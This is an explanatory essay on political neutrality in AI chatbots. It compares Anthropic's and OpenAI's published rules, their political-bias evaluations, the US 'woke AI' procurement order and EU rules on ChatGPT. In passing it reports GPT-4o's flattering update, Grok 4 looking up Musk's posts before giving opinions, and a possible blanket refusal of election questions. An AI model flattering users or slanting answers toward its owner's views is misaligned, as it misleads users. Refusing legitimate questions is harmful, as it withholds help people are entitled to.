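Anthropic aims to protect what it calls epistemic autonomy, people's ability to reach their own conclusions by their own reasoning. So on political subjects, Claude should by default give balanced information, prefer neutral terms to loaded ones, and present several perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus. Like most professionals who deal with the public, it should generally not volunteer political opinions. It should also help people weigh evidence for themselves. Anthropic accepts some dependence, since people reasonably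 trust an encyclopedia they can't check, but it wants that trust to depend on whether the source is reliable.

A model that withholds its opinions could easily become vague. Anthropic tries to prevent this by treating deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy or placate someone, as a breach of honesty that it calls "epistemic cowardice". Claude may decline to give its opinion on abortion, provided it doesn't pretend that the arguments are unclear. It must not blur the answer to a factual question to avoid annoying half the people asking. Claude should express the level of confidence that the evidence warrants, even if this conflicts with an official body's position.

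Anthropic also counts selective emphasis and misleading framing as deception, even when every sentence is true. Its suggested rule of thumb for manipulation is that if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it was trying to influence them, something is probably wrong.

Businesses that build products on Claude can switch off some of these defaults. A debate-training app, for instance, can ask for one-sided speeches. But businesses may not use Claude to deceive users in ways that could harm them. Anthropic's usage policy also restricts persuasion campaigns. The version that applies from 12 November 2026 bans fake accounts, invented news sites and hidden sources in influence operations, according to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*. The same revision still forbids deceptive voter targeting but drops a blanket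 ban on personalised targeting, so a campaign may now use Claude to prepare voter information in several languages.

### OpenAI's rule about what the model knows of you

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" among the defaults in the first version, from 2024. This was blunter than anything in Anthropic's constitution, and it was hard to defend when a user believes, for example, that antibiotics cure colds. By February 2025, *Sharing the latest Model Spec* had a section titled "Seek the truth together", which included the narrower aim of not steering users with an agenda.

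The latest version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes a reorganisation around five values, starting with faithfulness to human intent. OpenAI sets the limits, developers direct their own products within them, and users direct the model within the limits set by both. Objectivity remains a default. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users and developers can explicitly request a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want one from what they might like to hear.

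One of the new examples, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, applies this to memory. A user who once mentioned being "a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision on how far courts should defer to government agencies. The good answer gives both supporters' and critics' views, while the bad one opens with the claim that the court's conservative majority is making it harder for agencies to do their jobs. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* adds OpenAI's general principle that users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation.

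In the notation used earlier, m can change which details an answer includes but shouldn't change its slant. This rule addresses the failure that PersistBench tested for, but it is still an aim. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI concedes its current models do not fully reflect the new text.

The two companies reach similar political defaults in different ways. OpenAI relies mainly on rules and a ranking of who can override them, while Anthropic mostly describes a character and trusts the model's judgment. Anthropic grants that rules are more predictable and make violations easier to spot, but thinks they fail in situations nobody foresaw. thezvi prefers Anthropic's approach and complains that many of OpenAI's new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. That complaint fairly applies to the example of the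 committed Democrat. A harder case would be a user whose notes show that she writes speeches for a Democratic senator, and who may well want a partisan briefing but hasn't asked for one.

xAI has described its aim for Grok more briefly, as building an AI that is "maximally truth-seeking". That gives clear direction on whether a minimum-wage rise cost jobs. It gives much less on whether the higher pay was worth it, because finding more facts doesn't settle how to weigh them.

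### What an even-handedness score measures

Both OpenAI and Anthropic published tests of political bias in late 2025. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs*, from October, used about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five questions per topic worded from strongly liberal to strongly conservative. A language model scored the answers for five faults: stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, and refusing without good reason. OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. It also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in real use showed signs of political bias.

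The second figure looks low partly because it is a share of all answers, including recipes and computer code. If one answer in 100 touches on politics, 0.01% of all answers would be 1% of the political ones. At 2.5 billion messages a day, 0.01% would be up to 250,000 answers.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude*, from November, tested models with pairs of prompts, typically requesting the same piece of writing for a left-leaning position and for the opposing one. A model passes a pair if its two answers are similar in depth, engagement and quality of evidence. Across 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4 66%.

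A score of 94% means that about 81 pairs failed, but it doesn't show which side those failures favoured. The model is slightly inconsistent if 40 favoured the left and 41 the right, but it has a political lean if all 81 favoured the same side. A model can also pass by writing two equally weak essays, which is one reason Anthropic counted refusals and mentions of opposing views separately.

Testers also learn little about a model's latent slant by asking it to argue for a side. GPT-4o could have written equally good essays for and against strikes and still favored one side when asked only for a history of the Seattle strike. To detect that slant, testers need to ask neutral questions and, ideally, have the answers judged by readers from both parties who don't know which model wrote them.

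Each company ran its own test and used language models as graders. Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade answers, and its grades closely matched Claude's. This agreement is useful evidence against simple favouritism, but models from different companies often give the same arguments, so they could also share a standard of balance. Anthropic published its prompts and grading method, so outsiders can rerun the test. All these models are now out of date, and both tests dealt mainly with American politics.

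### American and European rules

The main US federal rule on neutrality in language models applies to what the government buys. President Trump's July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Truth-seeking includes acknowledging uncertainty where information is incomplete. Under the neutrality principle, developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user prompts for them or can readily see them. The order names diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideological dogma.

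The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025 on putting the principles into contracts. Agencies must obtain documents from the vendor, such as its acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, and give users a way to report answers that break the principles. The order allows vendors to meet the transparency requirement by disclosing information such as system prompts and test results, without handing over the model's weights.

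None of this directly governs what ChatGPT tells the public, but it could affect the public indirectly because training a separate model for one customer is expensive. A company that retrains its main model to satisfy federal buyers changes p for everyone, whereas one that writes a special system prompt for those buyers changes only s, and other users see no difference.

The European Union's AI Act applies to private companies' products. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique materially distorts people's behaviour by impairing their ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A separate ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. These bans could apply to a chatbot that tricks lonely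 pensioners out of their savings, but an accurate history summary with a mild slant would not come close to meeting any of the conditions.

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the EU law that comes closest to addressing the problem of scale. It sets extra duties for online services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It is the first AI chatbot to receive the designation. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, more than three times the threshold (Search Engine Journal, *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*).

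OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to elections, fundamental rights and users' wellbeing. It must also pay for a yearly outside audit and give vetted researchers access to data. Fines can reach 6% of global annual revenue. The designation isn't a finding that OpenAI did anything wrong.

It is unclear how much of ChatGPT these duties cover. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* quotes the Commission as calling it a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers prompts partly by searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, describe the duties as applying to the search function and expect the Commission's supervision to settle many of the open questions. If the duties cover only answers that involve a search,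 a bias in the model's weights would go unreviewed whenever it answers from memory, which would be odd because the same weights produce both kinds of answer. OpenAI also has duties under the AI Act, and the two sets "do not map neatly" onto each other, according to Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine*.

### Can anyone write a neutral rule?

Neutrality depends on value judgments. The Volokh Conspiracy's *OpenAI* (2025), a post on a blog written mostly by law professors, described OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec as "certainly not entirely viewpoint-neutral". It pointed to rules against praising violent extremism and demeaning protected groups. It also reproduced OpenAI's recommended answer to a user who asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. The answer begins "Absolutely!" Many Americans would not object to that, but some would want it to mention the people who did not gain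 independence.

Anthropic admits that its approach isn't fully neutral between ethical positions, and says it aims for judgments that large numbers of the people affected can feel reasonably comfortable with. This more modest aim is sensible, because one answer can be more even-handed than another even if none is perfectly neutral. But it leaves open which people would be comfortable. Judging by the study that compared Claude's values with 90 national averages, they live disproportionately in northern Europe and the English-speaking countries.

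A related objection is that a company still sets the defaults. Under OpenAI's scheme, the highest-ranking instructions can come only from the Model Spec. Developers and users can adjust much of the rest, but someone has to choose the defaults, which would otherwise be whatever training produced. The stronger worry is that the owner's opinions will affect the model's answers without anyone writing them into its instructions. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 sometimes searched for Elon Musk's posts before answering a controversial question. xAI explained that the model, when asked for its opinion, had reasoned that it should look for the company's or Musk's. The company changed the system prompt to stop this.

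Balance can also mislead. If Claude gave equal space to both sides on whether tax cuts pay for themselves, readers would think that economists are evenly divided. Anthropic therefore reserves balance for questions without a consensus and puts factual accuracy first. Deciding which questions have a consensus is still difficult. A model can make cranks seem credible by treating a settled question as open, or shut out a reasonable minority by treating an open question as settled. Few people complain that an answer was too polite to their opponents, so developers who fear accusations of bias have more reason to err by treating settled questions as open.

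Government rules on neutrality can push answers in one direction. The US order bans ideological dogmas in general but singles out a set of ideas that Trump's opponents mostly support. A vendor that wants to keep its contracts but isn't sure what the order prohibits will probably overcorrect on those ideas first. Defenders of the order can reply that a government is entitled to specify what it buys, and that a vendor can disclose its judgments rather than remove them. This defence is stronger for a tool that summarises tax forms than for a general model that the public also uses.

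The DSA asks companies to identify and reduce risks, which avoids defining neutrality. It is still open to the same objection, because someone at the Commission has to decide whether OpenAI has done enough about risks to elections. A cautious company might respond by making ChatGPT refuse all election questions. An explicit political standard is at least easier to challenge than that kind of refusal.

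### Published rules and outside audits

Publishing the rules is the easiest remedy. OpenAI keeps a public log of changes to the Model Spec on GitHub, a website for sharing code and documents, and Anthropic lets anyone reuse its constitution. Readers can see from the log that OpenAI added a section on memory in October 2026, but not whether ChatGPT's answers changed. A log of intended behavior wouldn't have caught the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users, because OpenAI never intended the flattery. xAI published Grok's prompts, but that didn't prevent Grok's breakdown in July 2025.

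The documents are also hard to read. Anthropic wrote the constitution primarily for Claude to learn from and expected much of the detail to interest few human readers. In *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, Shany objects that Anthropic never justifies this expectation and could have produced a version for the public. A short list of political defaults, with examples of good and bad answers, would probably help most users more than the full text.

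Published rules are more valuable when someone outside the company checks whether its models follow them. *SpecEval* (2025) does this by comparing a company's written rules, its model's answers, and its own model's judgments of whether those answers follow the rules. If OpenAI's model judges that OpenAI's model broke OpenAI's rule, the company cannot easily attribute the result to a hostile auditor. A pass is much weaker evidence, because the model that judges the answer may miss the same problems as the model that wrote it.

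The DSA audits add legal force, but a yearly audit is too slow for sudden faults like the one in GPT-4o. Audits are better suited to persistent, less visible problems, such as a lean in the model's answers or worse answers in Swahili. They would also need to vary the cues about who the user is, because different cues can give opposite results. Access to data may be more useful than the audits. Vetted researchers could, in principle, compare the answers that real users got to similar political questions, which no test with invented prompts can do.

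### Choosing a slant, or choosing a company

Users could also set their own defaults. A socialist could ask for socialist commentary and a libertarian for libertarian commentary, so that no company's idea of balance reached everybody, but each user might then hear mainly their own side. OpenAI already permits this when the request is explicit. Its distinction between a slant the user requests and one the software infers is a good compromise, because a user who requested a slant knows it is there and can switch it off. Most people will probably leave the settings alone, so the choice of default still matters.

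The DSA similarly requires services that use recommender systems to offer a version that doesn't rely on profiling. It is unclear whether this covers a chatbot that selects from its stored notes about a user, but a button that reruns a political question without those notes would be easy to build and would let people check OpenAI's promise that they shouldn't have to wonder.

The last remedy is competition. Suppose each company's model has a lean that is as likely to go one way as the other. If the public divides among several models, their leans partly cancel. The typical size of the overall push, relative to one model serving everyone, is

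√(S + ρ(1 − S))

where S is the sum of the squared audience shares and ρ is the correlation between the companies' leans. The table gives the result for four models.

| Audiences of the four models | Leans unrelated (ρ = 0) | Leans moderately alike (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% each | 50% | 79% |
| 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% | 72% | 87% |

Four equal and independent companies would halve the typical push. The reduction is only 13% if one company dominates and the models' leans are moderately alike. The second case looks closer to the present market, given ChatGPT's size and experiments in which five companies' models kept producing the same main argument.

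Competition has another benefit that the formula leaves out. Someone who notices that ChatGPT and Claude give conflicting answers about the minimum wage learns that at least one answer reflects a debatable choice.
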